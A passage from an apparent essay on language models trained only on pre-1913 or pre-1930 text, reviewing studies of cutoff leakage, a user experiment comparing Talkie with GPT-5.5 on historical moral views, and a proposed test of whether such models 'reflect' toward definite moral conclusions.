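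Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried harder to prevent leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 and built its practice answers almost entirely from words in old documents. When they tested it on historical events, its prediction error rose around the cutoff date, as it should. But information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 still leaked in, because the filters had dated some journals by their first issue and let in later volumes. The team warns that later social values may also have leaked in unnoticed. A slightly too modern view of women is harder to spot than a wrong fact about a president.

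In a psychology experiment, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026, *Time Machine Experiments*) randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk to either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants then guessed how their model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people now and a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

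After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66. Those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group's rating of people today changed much. Participants who talked to Talkie were also more likely to report seeing the past differently, but there was little sign that they reconsidered their own values more than the others did. Twenty minutes with a chatbot is a weak test, but if people easily moved from "they were wrong" to "we may be wrong too", we might have expected the Talkie group to reconsider their values more.

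### Why disagreement is not reflection

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve moral questions in the study, but this doesn't measure how far morality has moved since 1930. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, including four from a list of those on which American opinion had changed most, and they describe the twelve as a sample of contested positions, not of morality in general. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose one.

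Even a perfectly fair set of questions would only show that Talkie imitates its period. It gives the answers that people in its texts tended to give, which is what its designers trained it to do. We already knew that people in 1930 disagreed with us about interracial marriage. We want to know whether they would still have disagreed after learning more and thinking longer, and the model's first answer can't show that.

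Talkie's reasons are more useful. It rejected interracial marriage because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This is partly a prediction about how such marriages turn out, so evidence could count against it. It supported the death penalty because murder is so dreadful that no punishment could be too severe. That is a judgement about what murderers deserve, and it's much harder to think of a fact that would change it. Extrapolation could begin by testing the first kind of reason against evidence, to find out how much disagreement was left.

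### A test that would tell us more

An experiment on reflection would have to change what the model knows and then watch where it goes. It might run like this:

1. Before questioning the model, researchers list the moral changes they will study. They include refusals and losses of standing as well as extensions.
2. They ask many copies of the model for a verdict and its reasons on each question.
3. They give the copies relevant facts and the best arguments on both sides, all from before the cutoff date, without revealing what later generations decided. Different copies get the material in different orders.
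4. They give other copies irrelevant reading of the same length, or equally skilful arguments for something that most people now find repellent, such as sterilising the poor by force.
5. They check whether the copies come to agree with each other before comparing them with anyone alive today.

If copies that read the material in different orders reached the same conclusion, and also resisted the repellent arguments, we would have some evidence that reflection from those starting points leads to a definite conclusion. If each copy adopted the last argument it had read, we would learn only that the model is easily swayed. Either result would be informative about spread, which is what we most need to know. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing Talkie with its modern twin and building a series of models with different cutoff dates, and both would help here. If models with cutoffs of 1860, 1890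 and 1930 all moved in the same direction, it would be harder to attribute the movement to one model's quirks.

Agreement between the copies would still not show that they were right. They all learned from much the same books, so their judgments are largely not independent. A model might also imitate reflection without doing any. Many characters in Victorian novels come to see that they were wrong, and a model trained on enough of these novels could produce a moving change of heart whenever the conversation seemed to call for one.

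In practice, the models that know little enough about later history to suit the test can't yet reason well enough to take it. When Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models examples of computer programs, the models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. On questions about knowledge and inference, the conversational version of Talkie scored 23 out of 100 when it wrote its own answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored 96. Talkie did better than the other models tested when the researchers measured which of several given answers it gave the highest probability, but this requires recognising how people wrote, not reasoning.

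Modern models have the opposite problem, because their training data includes the outcome. A model asked to reason as a member of Parliament in 1787 may well conclude that slavery should end, but it was trained on accounts of abolition and on modern judgments of the people who opposed it. Yakura and colleagues cite research showing that instructions to ignore later knowledge do not reliably remove it. Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models tend to exaggerate the past, for instance by making female characters too pious. If a model portrays an eighteenth-century slave trader as a cartoon villain, his views will look easier to correct than they were.

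The same experiment would be easier to check in physics. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, astronomers could check its equations against the motions of the planets. We could check a model that discovered women's suffrage only against the opinions of later people, and we are partly trying to find out whether those opinions are an improvement.

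Researchers could avoid some of this by inventing societies, which would have no real history for the models to have learned. They could describe a people with unfamiliar customs, state what its members believe and value, hide a few factual mistakes in those beliefs, and ask several strong models where its morality would lead. The models' answers would still reflect modern attitudes, so the invented values would have to be ones that modern readers find hard to rank. If models from different developers identified the same mistakes but gave different answers about what the society should do, that would suggest that extrapolation can be used to correct factual errors but not to choose between values.
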